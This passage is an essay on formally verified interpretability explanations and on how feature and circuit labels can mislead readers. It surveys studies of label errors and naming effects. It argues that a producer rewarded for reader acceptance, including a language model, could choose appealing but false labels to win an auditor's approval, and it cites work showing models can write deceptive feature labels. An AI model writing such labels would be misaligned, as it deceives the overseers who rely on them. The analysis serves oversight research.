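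People can also formalise a claim twice, independently, and prove the two versions equivalent. This is good evidence that the formalisation is right, unless both versions rest on the same misunderstanding. The project also regularly runs AlphaProof on its statements to search for proofs and disproofs. When a supposedly hard problem turns out to be easy, the statement is often wrong.

### From "maximum" to "safe"

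All of these methods work for the theorem about the network that finds the largest of four numbers. "Maximum" has a standard definition, and two laws determine it completely: the maximum belongs to the list, and no member is larger. A second definition, which sorts the list and takes the last number, is provably equivalent. You can test the definition of accuracy too. A network that always answers 63 should score

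$$1-\left(\tfrac{63}{64}\right)^4 \approx 6.1\%,$$

because that is the share of lists containing a 63. If the formal definition gives another number, it is wrong. A person still has to decide whether accuracy on uniformly random lists is the right thing to measure, but the choice is visible in the statement and easy to discuss.

For "safe output", the statement could be just as short:

$$\text{for every input } x,\quad \mathrm{Safe}(M(x)).$$

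The statement's being short doesn't help here, because all the difficulty is in the definition of $\mathrm{Safe}$, and no library has a standard one. Developers might define an output as safe if a trained classifier gives it a low risk score. The theorem would then be about the classifier's scores, and "safe" would be a label on another neural network.

Test lemmas are also much weaker here, because nobody knows a few laws that settle every case, as the two laws for the maximum do. Developers could check that the definition accepts an empty reply and rejects a particular set of instructions for making a bomb, but a definition can pass thousands of such tests and still be wrong about the next output.

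If two teams formalised "safe output" independently, their definitions would probably disagree. A solver could look for texts that one definition accepts and the other rejects. People could usefully argue about those texts, but they could not prove mathematically which team was right. Automated attacks have a similar limit. A program could show that a model which never replies satisfies the specification, or find a text that the definition wrongly allows, but someone has to recognise the text as harmful. An unexpectedly easy proof is also harder to interpret than in mathematics, since it could mean that the definition is weak or that the model is simple.

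The methods work better for narrow substitutes such as a list of forbidden passwords, though whoever writes the definition still has to decide whether a password printed backwards counts.

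## How often labels and contents come apart

Neuro-symbolic AI systems combine a neural network with written rules. In a driving system, the network might report whether a camera image contains a pedestrian or a red light, and a program then applies the rule that the car must stop for either. These systems are a good place to start checking labels because people choose the labels before training and know what each one should mean.

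### Rules that work under the wrong names

Developers usually train these systems only on images and correct actions, because marking every pedestrian and traffic light is expensive. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) describe how a network can report "red light" whenever it sees a pedestrian and still make the car stop at the right times. They call this a reasoning shortcut, in which the system gives accurate answers and obeys its rules but its concepts have the wrong meanings.

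More data doesn't help here, because the rule is to stop for both pedestrians and red lights. The mistake causes problems when the difference between them matters. If the car stops for a pedestrian and explains why, its explanation will cite a red light that isn't there. If developers reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will also drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. Formal verification has the same weakness when engineers use a trained network to define "pedestrian". A proof that the car always stops for pedestrians then covers whatever the network labels as a pedestrian.

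Marconato and colleagues also give an example that is small enough to count. A network reads images of handwritten digits one at a time, and a program adds the two numbers it reports. The training data consist of only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If $m(4)$ is the number the network reports for a picture of a 4, the data require only that

$$m(4)+m(5)=9, \qquad m(3)+m(2)=5.$$

Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so $10 \times 6 = 60$ ways of reading the four digits fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong. For example, the network could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Even if the network must report a different number for each of the four shapes, 36 readings still fit.

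Training on more sums rules out more wrong readings of the digits. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two sums fix the readings of 0 and 1, but the network can still read a 2 as 2, 3 or 4 and adjust its readings of 3 and 4 to match. This leaves three ways to read the digits, two of them wrong. If the training data include every pair of digits, only the right reading is left, because two pictures of the same digit $c$ must add up to $2c$, which forces the network to read each as $c$ (*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, 2023). This works only if the network reads the pictures separately. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues point out in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) that a network that sees both pictures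 at once can swap the digits, reporting 1 and 3 for a 3 and a 1.

There is a general formula for the number of shortcuts. Let $g$ be the true concepts in an input, $\beta(g)$ the answer the rules give for them, and $\alpha(g)$ the concepts the network reports instead. If every input has definite concepts and every combination of concepts has one answer, the number of wrong readings is

$$\#\{\alpha : \beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\}-1.$$

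When the training data are complete and the network can learn any reading, each answer that $M$ combinations share multiplies the number of readings that fit the data by $M^M$. For XOR on two bits, two combinations give 0 and two give 1, so $2^2 \times 2^2 = 16$ readings fit, and 15 of them are wrong. If the network has to read each bit separately and in the same way, the only wrong reading left swaps 0 and 1.

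The formula counts the shortcuts a network could learn, and experiments show that networks do learn them. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tested DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic system, on tasks with known shortcuts. They scored its concepts by F1, which is 100% when the network finds every instance of every concept and raises no false alarms. DeepProbLog scored 4% on digit addition when every training pair was two even digits or two odd digits, and 25% on a task about patterns of coloured shapes. With a different network design and one labelled example of each concept, the scores rose to 96% and 94%.

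So labels can be almost entirely wrong in a system that obeys its rules, and a little direct evidence of what the labels mean can correct most of them. These scores don't measure how common the problem is, since researchers picked the tasks because they have shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues say shortcuts occur in many standard benchmarks, but that their frequency in real applications is hard to estimate.

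### Good scores for features of an untrained model

Language models usually label the features of a replacement network, and often score the labels too. In one common test, the scoring model receives a label and passages with certain words marked, and has to predict whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. A label gets a high score if it helps the scoring model predict correctly.

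In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether these scores fall when the underlying model has learned nothing. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. At each size, they trained sparse autoencoders on the normal model, on copies with their weights replaced by random numbers, and on the model before training. As a control, they fed the normal model fresh random noise in place of each word, so no feature could reliably respond to any word. They then had a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 label and score 100 features from each autoencoder.

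For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was clearer for the smaller models, and earlier work on single-layer transformers had also found a clear gap.

The labels for the random models can be accurate. A network with random weights still represents the word "river" differently from other words, so a feature can respond to "river" and be labeled correctly. But the scoring test only checks which words activate the feature, so we can't infer from the label that the model has learned something about rivers or uses the feature to produce its output.

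Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature, and this measurement did separate the trained models from the random ones. In every layer of the random models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, later layers had features that responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Training therefore produces different features, but the usual label scores don't reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues tested one family of models with one labelling model, and they don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained networks.

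### Different features from each training run

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, using the same data and changing only the random starting weights. Just 30% of the features appeared in different runs. If the features were simply the variables that the language model uses, the starting weights should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the model's activations, but not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

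Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement in a smaller setting. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature pointing within about 45 degrees of it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

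Removing the stable features, the ones that came back, hurt the model's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The stable features' labels also scored better, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores. The two groups had different kinds of labels. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only a label, GPT-5 identified which group the feature belonged to with 88% accuracy.

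Together, unstable features cover much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they are not just noise, but each run divides the region differently. A label can therefore correctly describe what activates one of these features and still mislead a reader who takes it for a fact about the model, since another run would have produced different features with different labels. A reader who sees only one run cannot directly tell which features would reappear in another.

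### What a bound on a replacement network covers

For a sparse autoencoder at layer $k$, Ladner and Althoff prove that

$$\| h - \mathrm{SAE}_k(h) \|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for all } h \in \mathcal{H}_k,$$

so no entry of the reconstructed vector is off by more than $\delta$. For a transcoder, they bound the difference between its output and the MLP's in the same way.

The guarantee depends on the set $\mathcal{H}_k$. Ladner and Althoff took 1,000 sentences, 200 of them for testing, and in each picked a word with many dictionary meanings. They reworded the text before that word, recorded the model's activations at the word for each version, and drew the smallest box that contained all of them. The proof covers every point in the box, including many that no sentence produces. It applies to one layer at a time. Chaining the layers into a guarantee for the whole model would require larger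 boxes, about five times as large at layer 6 of GPT-2.

The match is fairly good in the early layers of GPT-2. At layer 1, the proved bound on the autoencoder's error is typically below 1, about as much as the activations change when a sentence is reworded. The match gets worse in later layers, where Ladner and Althoff doubt that the features can still be interpreted meaningfully. The largest errors they could find grew along with the proved bound, so they don't attribute the decline to the proof method.

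To measure how much the features change, they searched each box for the point whose 20 most active features differed most from those of the original sentence. The overlap score is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The table gives the range across five model families, averaged over layers.

| Change to the text before the word | Average overlap | Roughly how many of 20 features are shared |
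|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 0.37 to 0.79 | 11 to 18 |
| All content words replaced by synonyms | 0.18 to 0.62 | 6 to 15 |
| Sentence rephrased by a language model | 0.13 to 0.54 | 5 to 14 |

Someone comparing the actual sentences would probably see smaller changes, because the search could pick any point in the box. But a search can miss the worst point, so the true minimum may be lower.

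The example about culturing a pathogen came from a search like this. The request asks how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment available online, and the only change is from "someone" to "somebody". The search was for a point in the resulting region where the biological features were weakest. None of the eight most active features for the original request is labelled "pathogen". Four have biological labels, such as "mold growth and health implications", and another is labelled "copyright / licensing". At the point the search found, the biological features have dropped out, and the closest match to "workplace culture" is a feature about professional accountability. "Pathogen" and "workplace culture" are therefore loose names for lists of labels, and each label is only a summary.

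Ladner and Althoff can also prove that some features stay in the top 20. The verifier calculates the lowest and highest value each feature can take anywhere in the box. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. Only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features at layer 6 of GPT-2 passed this test, even after retraining. Some of the others may stay too, so the true number that survive is between this guaranteed minimum and what the search found.

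Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, since the same edits sometimes change its predictions. When an edit changes GPT-2's behaviour, an accurate replacement network should change its features too. The retrained autoencoder follows GPT-2 more closely than the original did, so Ladner and Althoff think it reasonable to attribute the remaining instability to GPT-2. The overlap scores therefore do not measure how often labels are wrong.

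Like the other certificates, the bound covers only the network's computation, not the labels. Retraining can improve the bound while making the labels less reliable. It changed the autoencoder's weights and reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, so the old labels would need checking again. Ladner and Althoff add that a replacement network can match its model well and still have no feature for something unsafe, so there is nothing to label.

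### Different settings, different circuits

Finding a circuit doesn't require a replacement network, but analysts still have to make choices, such as how to switch off components and how to score what is left. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much these choices affect the conclusion, using GPT-2 and the task from the Pythia experiments, naming the person who receives something. Mahale varied seven choices, using only options from published software, and fixed the analysis plan before the main run.

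Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. A short program turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, describing whether the behaviour comes mainly from early, middle or late layers and how widely it is spread. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) to a few components in late layers.

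Some of the disagreement is only about circuit size. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers were responsible. The scoring method was the most influential single choice, but requiring everyone to use the same one reduced disagreement only from the original 73.2% to 59.4%.

The evidence suggests that these were not all descriptions of the same mechanism, found in different places. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. When Mahale ran the circuits on the same sentences, two circuits were both right or both wrong about 60% of the time, hardly more than expected by chance given their accuracy. But the circuits weren't arbitrary. With size held fixed, their statements disagreed on 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits.

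The experiment used one small model on one task and had no human analysts. Real analysts would favour some settings over others, so they might agree more often than in these results. They would also have to choose their own words, which would add disagreement that Mahale's fixed program excluded. The surviving circuits are unbalanced, since 52% of them came from one of the four scoring methods.

### Language models as circuit explainers

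Mahale's study could show that statements conflict, but not which ones were right. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used networks whose components have known functions. Earlier researchers had trained 84 small transformers so that particular components carry out particular steps of a known program, such as counting or sorting. Khan and colleagues wrote correct descriptions of 163 of these components and asked language models to work out what each one does.

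Each language model could run code on the network. It observed a component, proposed what the component does, and designed an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refuted the proposal, it tried again, up to three times. Finally, it chose one of five general roles for the component, described it in a sentence, and said what the whole network does. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded each description as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1). The lower of the two grades counted, which limits how much a model can gain by favouring its own answers. These grades agreed well with human grades on a sample.

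The last column of the table is from a separate test on a 10-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. In that test, three people graded the descriptions.

| Language model | Right role | Average description grade | Right about the whole network | Llama circuit: right / partly right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 / 2 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 / 2 / 7 |
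| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 / 3 / 1 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | not tested |

The role scores look better than they are, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role and a model that always chose it would score 44%. The description grades better reflect what a reader would get from a label, and even the best average is only slightly above "partly right". Newer language models would probably do better.

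In a sample of 17 components, nearly all of the stronger models' first proposals followed from what the models had observed. The models failed more often at testing the proposals. About half of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code ended in an error, and some tests left out part of the claim. For example, one network has a component that picks out words typical of spam. A language model proposed that it detects spam patterns by combining information from earlier words, and planned to test this by altering the component's activity at spam words and checking whether performance dropped. Performance could drop even if the component combined nothing, yet the drop would seem to confirm the whole description.

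A model can also get the right answer without examining the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without prescribing a procedure. It identified the overall task as often as the structured system did when both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 4 cases it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network, so those answers are not evidence about what happens inside the network.

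The Llama circuit is the more realistic test because nobody built that model to contain a known program. Khan and colleagues established what each component does by intervening on it. Some components look important because the answer can be read from their activity, but the model barely depends on them. Gemini often described these components as producing the answer. That is largely why it did so badly here, although its descriptions of the small networks had received the best grades. Claude recognised that these components were redundant and correctly identified the heads that carry the numbers to where the model adds them, so 8 of its 10 labels matched the intervention results.

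## How names change what readers believe

A wrong label does little harm if readers ignore it and go by the evidence. Psychologists and software engineers have tested how far readers do this, though mostly with explanations of people's behaviour and with ordinary computer programs.

### Informing and persuading

A label informs readers when it gives them evidence. Persuasion is a change in belief that comes from how someone puts a claim and not from evidence for it. To look for it, hold the certificate fixed, change only the label, and see whether the reader's conclusion moves. Let $B(q \mid T, L)$ be how probable readers think a claim $q$ is after reading the theorem $T$ with the label $L$. Replacing a neutral tag $L_0$, such as "G1", with $L$ changes their belief by

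$$\Delta = B(q \mid T, L) - B(q \mid T, L_0).$$

The choice of $q$ matters because the theorem settles some questions and not others. For the network that finds the largest of four numbers, the theorem settles whether the network is right on at least 95.31% of lists, so the label shouldn't affect readers' answers to that question. The theorem doesn't settle whether the network is reliable when all four numbers are small, so readers who have only the theorem should say they can't tell. If the label "computes the maximum" makes them say yes, the label has changed their answer.

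This response could still be reasonable, because a label can be evidence. If a careful researcher has studied a component and calls it the "size direction", a reader who trusts the researcher learns something from the name. Experimenters can remove this evidence by inventing the label or taking it from something unrelated, so that any shift towards what the label suggests is persuasion. McDermott's renaming test only takes names away, whereas this test also tries wrong names. Readers who are misled by a false label aren't necessarily foolish, since they may have had good reason to expect an honest one.

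### What a made-up word adds

In a play by Molière, a student explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", and his examiners applaud. *The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) tested whether ordinary readers also accept an empty label as an explanation. In each of three experiments, 160 American adults read one of four stories about someone behaving oddly. In one, Randy takes a valuable painting from his office after a co-worker jokes that he should. Some readers learned that Randy has a tendency to imitate people and obey commands, while others learned that he has "Depathapy", defined as the same tendency. The researchers had made the word up, so it added nothing to the description.

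Readers still preferred the explanation with the word in it, rating it 4.40 on average on a 1-to-7 scale, against 3.40 for the one without it. The word also made them more confident that other people with the tendency would act the same way (5.31 against 4.29) and made them blame the person less (4.55 against 5.40).

In the second experiment, both versions called the tendency a "condition", and the name still helped (4.39 versus 3.58). In the third, both versions said the condition causes the tendency, and the name no longer made a significant difference. Giffin and colleagues conclude that readers take a name as a sign of some hidden cause.

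The effect has held up better than this account of it. A replication with 314 people in Russia, *The Explanatory Effect of a Label* (2022), also found that the name made explanations more satisfying, but it didn't make people more likely to believe in a common cause. The paper suggests that the name leads readers to think of the behaviour as an illness. In a follow-up, 133 students answered the questions a week after reading a story. Those who had seen the name tended to forget it, but they still blamed the person less and expected others to behave in the same way.

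Familiar names probably influence readers more than invented ones do. In *Explaining without Information*, Hemmatian and Sloman found that people rate an explanation as less natural and less comprehensible if their community doesn't commonly use its label, even when the label only names the thing it is supposed to explain. This suggests that "deception" would sound like a better explanation than "$\rho$-set".

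Giffin and colleagues would not expect a similar effect for mathematical concepts, which people don't think of as causes. A direction in a network is a mathematical object, but many readers would probably take a "deception feature" to be the cause of the model's deception, so this exception may not apply. A bigger limitation is that these experiments compare a name with no name, so they don't test whether a false name leads readers to a false conclusion.

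Irrelevant science can also make an explanation more appealing. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the original 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues. One item asked why people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it, and the bad explanation just restated the finding. Novices and students, but not neuroscience experts, rated such explanations higher when they added that brain scans pointed to circuitry in the frontal lobe.

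Väth and colleagues got mixed results when they repeated this. Among 430 people online, the neuroscience raised ratings mainly for people with little expertise. In a classroom version, 887 students rated a single item on a scale from −2 to 2. The neuroscience lowered their rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed their rating of the bad one. Length may explain part of the original effect, since *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* found that people also prefer longer explanations. But Väth and colleagues cite several studies in which length alone didn't account for the effect. Pictures seem to influence readers less than words do. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated an earlier experiment on brain images ten times, with nearly 2,000 people, and found little or no effect.

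A meta-analysis of 60 experiments found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild effect overall. It affected how satisfied people felt more than how convincing they found the explanation or what verdicts they gave as mock jurors. So an auditor could like an explanation better because of its labels and still make the same decision about the model.

### Programmers and misleading names

Computer code is closer to a formal explanation, because it is exact and renaming a variable doesn't change what the program does. Avidan and Feitelson (2017), in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, asked nine professional developers to work out what six functions from widely used Java libraries do, with the functions' own names hidden. For each function, some developers saw the original variable names, while others started with single letters and got the real names in two stages.

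One function has variables called `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. It replaces each character in the first list with the character at the same position in the second. Given "hello", "el" and "ip", it turns every e into i and every l into p, which makes "hippo". Two of the four developers who saw the original names thought it replaces a whole piece of text with another, which would make "hiplo". Three of the four had said early on that the names alone made the function fairly clear, and only one of them changed his mind after reading further. All the developers who started with single-letter names got it right.

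Something similar happened with a function that shortens text, where a variable called `targetSting` (a typo for "target string") holds a number. One developer with the original names gave up after 21 minutes and another got it wrong, while everyone who started with letters in place of names succeeded.

The groups were tiny, and the developers who started with letters saw real names before they finished. Studying the code first may have protected them. If so, a label might do less damage when readers see it after the evidence.

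Avidan and Feitelson did not choose these functions for their bad names, and only realised how bad the names were when they ran the experiment. The original programmers presumably didn't mean to mislead anyone either. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) warns researchers that names which look fine to them may mislead the people they test. Labels for the parts of a network can presumably mislead readers in the same way, because the person who writes a label already knows what it is supposed to mean.

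A larger experiment found much less harm. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) tested 50 computer science students, who read short functions and predicted the output for a given input. They were right 40.5% of the time with the original names, 38.7% with uninformative names and 38.0% with misleading ones. The paper argues that misleading names can distort a reader's idea of what the code does, but the 0.7-point difference between misleading and uninformative names is weak evidence for that. The most experienced students, a small group, did better with misleading names than with the originals.

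Avidan and Feitelson asked developers what a function is for, which a name can suggest. The students in the other experiment had to work out one particular output, which requires reading the code line by line.

Removing names would also have a drawback. In three of Avidan and Feitelson's six functions, the original names made developers much faster. They understood a function that reverses part of a list in 2.5 to 8 minutes with its original names, and in 7 to 19 minutes when they started with letters in their place. Good names also help people find mistakes. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve*, 88 Java developers found a logic error about 14% faster when the names were more descriptive. The benefit showed up in more experienced developers and disappeared for syntax errors, which can be found without understanding the program. In Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt's *Shorter Identifier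 Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, 72 professional C# developers also found defects faster with whole words than with letters or abbreviations.

Not every study finds a benefit. In the experiments in *Meaningful Identifier Names* (2017), changing the names did not significantly affect how well people could modify code. Even single letters are not perfectly neutral tags, since the paper also found that programmers associate certain letters with certain meanings, such as `i` with a loop counter.

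### Language models and misleading names

Language models increasingly read and check technical work, so how names affect them matters too. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, came very close to testing whether names can persuade a model. They showed a model a piece of code and two descriptions, and asked which description fit the code. In one condition, they replaced the names in the code with placeholders such as `var0`. In another, they replaced them with names from an unrelated program, and the wrong description described that program.

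| Language model | Original names | Placeholders | Names from the other program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

The last three models did about as well with placeholders as with the real names, but false names still led them to the wrong description for more than a fifth of the programs. This is persuasion by the definition above, because the code was the same and the borrowed names were no evidence about it. Changing the prompts and fine-tuning the models did not remove their reliance on names.

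False names had little effect on a narrower question. Shen and colleagues asked three models to identify a variable's type, such as a number or a list, when the nearby code was enough to determine it. Renaming the variable raised or lowered accuracy by at most about three points.

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with stronger models. When functions were given names that imply the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for one that adds numbers, the models' accuracy at predicting outputs fell by 0.3 to 8.9 points. Removing the names did more damage when the models had to summarise what a larger piece of code is for, with GPT-4o's score falling from 87.3 to 58.7. GPT-4o's summary of one program's original code identified it as a Minesweeper game, but without the names its summary only described, line by line, how the program updates a grid.

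Language models may be a poor substitute for people in tests of labels, even though they cost less and don't tire. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave the students' tasks to seven small models. The best model was right 64.2% of the time with uninformative names but only 51.8% with misleading ones, and the second best fell from 44.0% to 34.2%. The students had lost less than a point. A label that misleads a model may therefore not mislead a person, and the models' scores don't show whether a label that is harmless to models would also be harmless to people.

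Most of these models are old, and newer ones are probably harder to fool. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026), a small case study of Claude Opus 4.6, found that the model corrected wrong names in readable code but kept them when it rewrote scrambled code. It often kept a wrong name even while describing the operation correctly.

### The missing experiment

For *How Do I Fool You?* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then showed several explanations of it to people who knew the bail system. All the explanations closely reproduced the model's decisions, but people were much more willing to trust the model when the explanation left out race and gender and cited factors they considered relevant. This suggests that an explanation can still mislead readers when its certificate only bounds how closely a stand-in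 matches a network. But the explanations cited different factors, so the experiment doesn't show how much changing only the names would affect trust.

No published experiment seems to have held a formally checked explanation of a network fixed and changed only its labels. This would be easy to do with the network that finds the largest of four numbers. Three groups of readers would get the same theorem and attention table, but the direction would be called "size direction" for the first group, "G1" for the second, and a false name such as "recency direction" for the third. Everyone would say which number in the list 12, 50, 3, 27 gets the most attention, which the table shows is 50. If the third group answered 27, the last number, more often than the second group did, the false name would have persuaded them against the evidence in the table.

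The experiments with code suggest that this would happen to some readers, especially those who only want the gist. People who worked through the table would probably get the answer right whatever the name. With a large language model, hardly anyone could check a feature's name against the weights, so readers would be worse placed than Avidan and Feitelson's developers, who had nearly everything they needed on the screen. A larger effect is therefore plausible, but no one has measured it. Expertise reduced the appeal of irrelevant neuroscience, but it may not reliably protect readers from misleading names, since the developers whom `searchChars` misled were professionals.

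The certificate's own effect on readers is also unknown. The word "verified" next to a label might make them trust the label more, while a plain statement of what the proof covers might make them more careful. Experimenters could test this by showing people the same labels with and without the certificate.

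## The argument that persuasion moves into the labels

The variable name `searchChars` misled professional developers by accident. A producer that can try many names and keep the ones readers accept could mislead people far more reliably. If so, proofs would not keep persuasion out of explanations, because it would move into the labels. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Several sets of labels fit the same certificate.
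2. The reader's decision depends on the labels.
3. The producer supplies the labels, and selection or training rewards it for winning the reader's acceptance.
4. The reader can't cheaply tell an accurate label from an appealing one.

If all four are true, selection will favour appealing labels, although everything the computer checked is correct.

Suppose a company wants an auditor to approve a language model. The company proves that a second model, acting as a judge, would pass at least 99.9% of the first model's replies. The proof relies on one direction in the network, and the activation along it is high for requests the model refuses. The company could label this direction "harmful request", "request that mentions weapons" or "wording the judge dislikes". The label doesn't change the theorem, but the auditor will be happiest with "harmful request".

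Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, analyse a similar situation in economics, where a persuader can't change the data people have seen but offers them an interpretation of it. People find an interpretation more compelling the better it fits the data. This limits the persuader, because interpretations that fit better also change people's beliefs less. The limit doesn't apply to labels, because the certificate would be the same under any of them. They all fit it equally well, so the producer can pick whichever changes the auditor's mind most. The limit applies again if the auditor has other evidence that the labels must fit, such as examples of requests that activate the direction.

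Aina's *Tailored Stories* finds that a persuader can have a lot of influence even without controlling or knowing the evidence people observe. Both papers assume a rule for how people choose between interpretations, so neither can show how often real auditors would be misled.

### How much choice the certificate leaves

The producer has almost no choice of labels for the network that finds the largest of four numbers, because readers can check a name like "size direction" against the attention table. A formalised label leaves the producer no choice at all, as long as readers don't read more into it than its formal definition.

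The producer has more choice with intermediate steps, because several algorithms can pass the same tests, and with properties like deception, because it can choose exactly how to define the word.

Each added component also multiplies the number of ways to label an explanation. If an explanation has ten components with four acceptable labels each, there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible combinations. Many of these would make no sense, but even a small fraction of them would give the producer plenty to choose from.

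### Decisions that need no labels

An auditor who only needs to know that a network is right on at least 95% of a stated set of inputs can ignore the labels. A narrow theorem can sometimes support a much bigger decision. Gross gave Filan the example of a proof that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. An attacker who could run arbitrary code on the browser could make it print, so the proof also rules out that class of attacks, and people can rely on it without understanding the browser's code.

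But "safe" has no exact meaning in software, unlike "click" and "print". Gross also doesn't expect useful compact proofs about the large models that companies deploy, unless developers first retrain them to be easier to interpret. In most high-stakes settings, he would rather have a model write ordinary software and then prove things about the software. Where that works, the labels on the model's components don't matter. This approach doesn't help an auditor who has to judge the language model itself. That auditor will usually care about inputs and kinds of harm that no theorem covers, and will probably turn to the labels to assess them.

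### Letting someone else write the labels

A regulator could require the company to hand over its proof without labels, and pay an independent team to write them. This would remove the company's direct influence. But the team may also have learned to please readers, and so may any language model it uses, since developers commonly train language models on human ratings. *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (2025) showed that language models can write misleading feature labels.

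Independent labels can also be wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) scored models on how well their descriptions of features matched existing automatic labels. An analysis attributed 43.5% of the errors to poor existing labels and 27% to the models under test. An auditor who used such labels as an answer key would sometimes reject a better description.

Rival producers could propose labels and criticise each other's. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, competition pushes persuaders towards interpretations that fit the data better, and these tend to leave people close to what they believed before. Competition might therefore stop producers from misleading the auditor, but teach the auditor little about the network.

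Jain (2023), in *Informing agents amidst biased narratives*, studies an honest party who supplies data and a biased one who interprets it. Supplying all the data can backfire, because more precise information can leave more room for misinterpretation. By analogy, publishing every component of a huge proof might give a biased labeller more room to mislead readers than a short version would.

### What it takes to catch a false label

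A false label leads to predictions that fail. Anyone who takes the name "recency direction" seriously will be wrong about the first list in which the last number isn't the largest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list two virtues of explanations that bear on this. An explanation should be falsifiable, and it should be "hard to vary", which means that it is at a local maximum of

$$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

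where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability of the observed data if the explanation $E$ is true, and $k(E)$ measures how complex $E$ is. A small change to a good explanation should therefore make it fit worse or make it more complicated. If the certificate is the only data, a change of name does neither, so labels are very easy to vary. They become harder to vary once readers derive predictions from them and count how many succeed.

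*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests labels on features that respond to both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, keeping only the features whose labels describe meaning. If these labels are right, the features should also respond to the sentence in Serbian, whether in Latin or Cyrillic letters.

Ten such tests are enough to reduce 1,000 candidate labels to one if each test eliminates half of those remaining. But the auditor has to know what the candidates are, and the producer normally shows only one. Someone who has thought of both "harmful request" and "request that mentions weapons" can tell them apart by trying a museum's question about medieval swords and a request for help with stalking a former partner. Distinguishing "harmful request" from "wording the judge dislikes" is harder, because the useful test cases are those where the judge is wrong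 about harm, and someone has to recognise harm better than the judge does to identify them. A producer that knows the tests in advance can also discard the labels that fail them and choose among the rest.

### How strongly selection favours appeal

Suppose a producer has $n$ sets of labels that fit the certificate equally well, and their appeal to the reader varies independently, following a normal distribution. If the producer keeps the most appealing set, its expected appeal, in standard deviations above the average, is

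$$m_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz,$$

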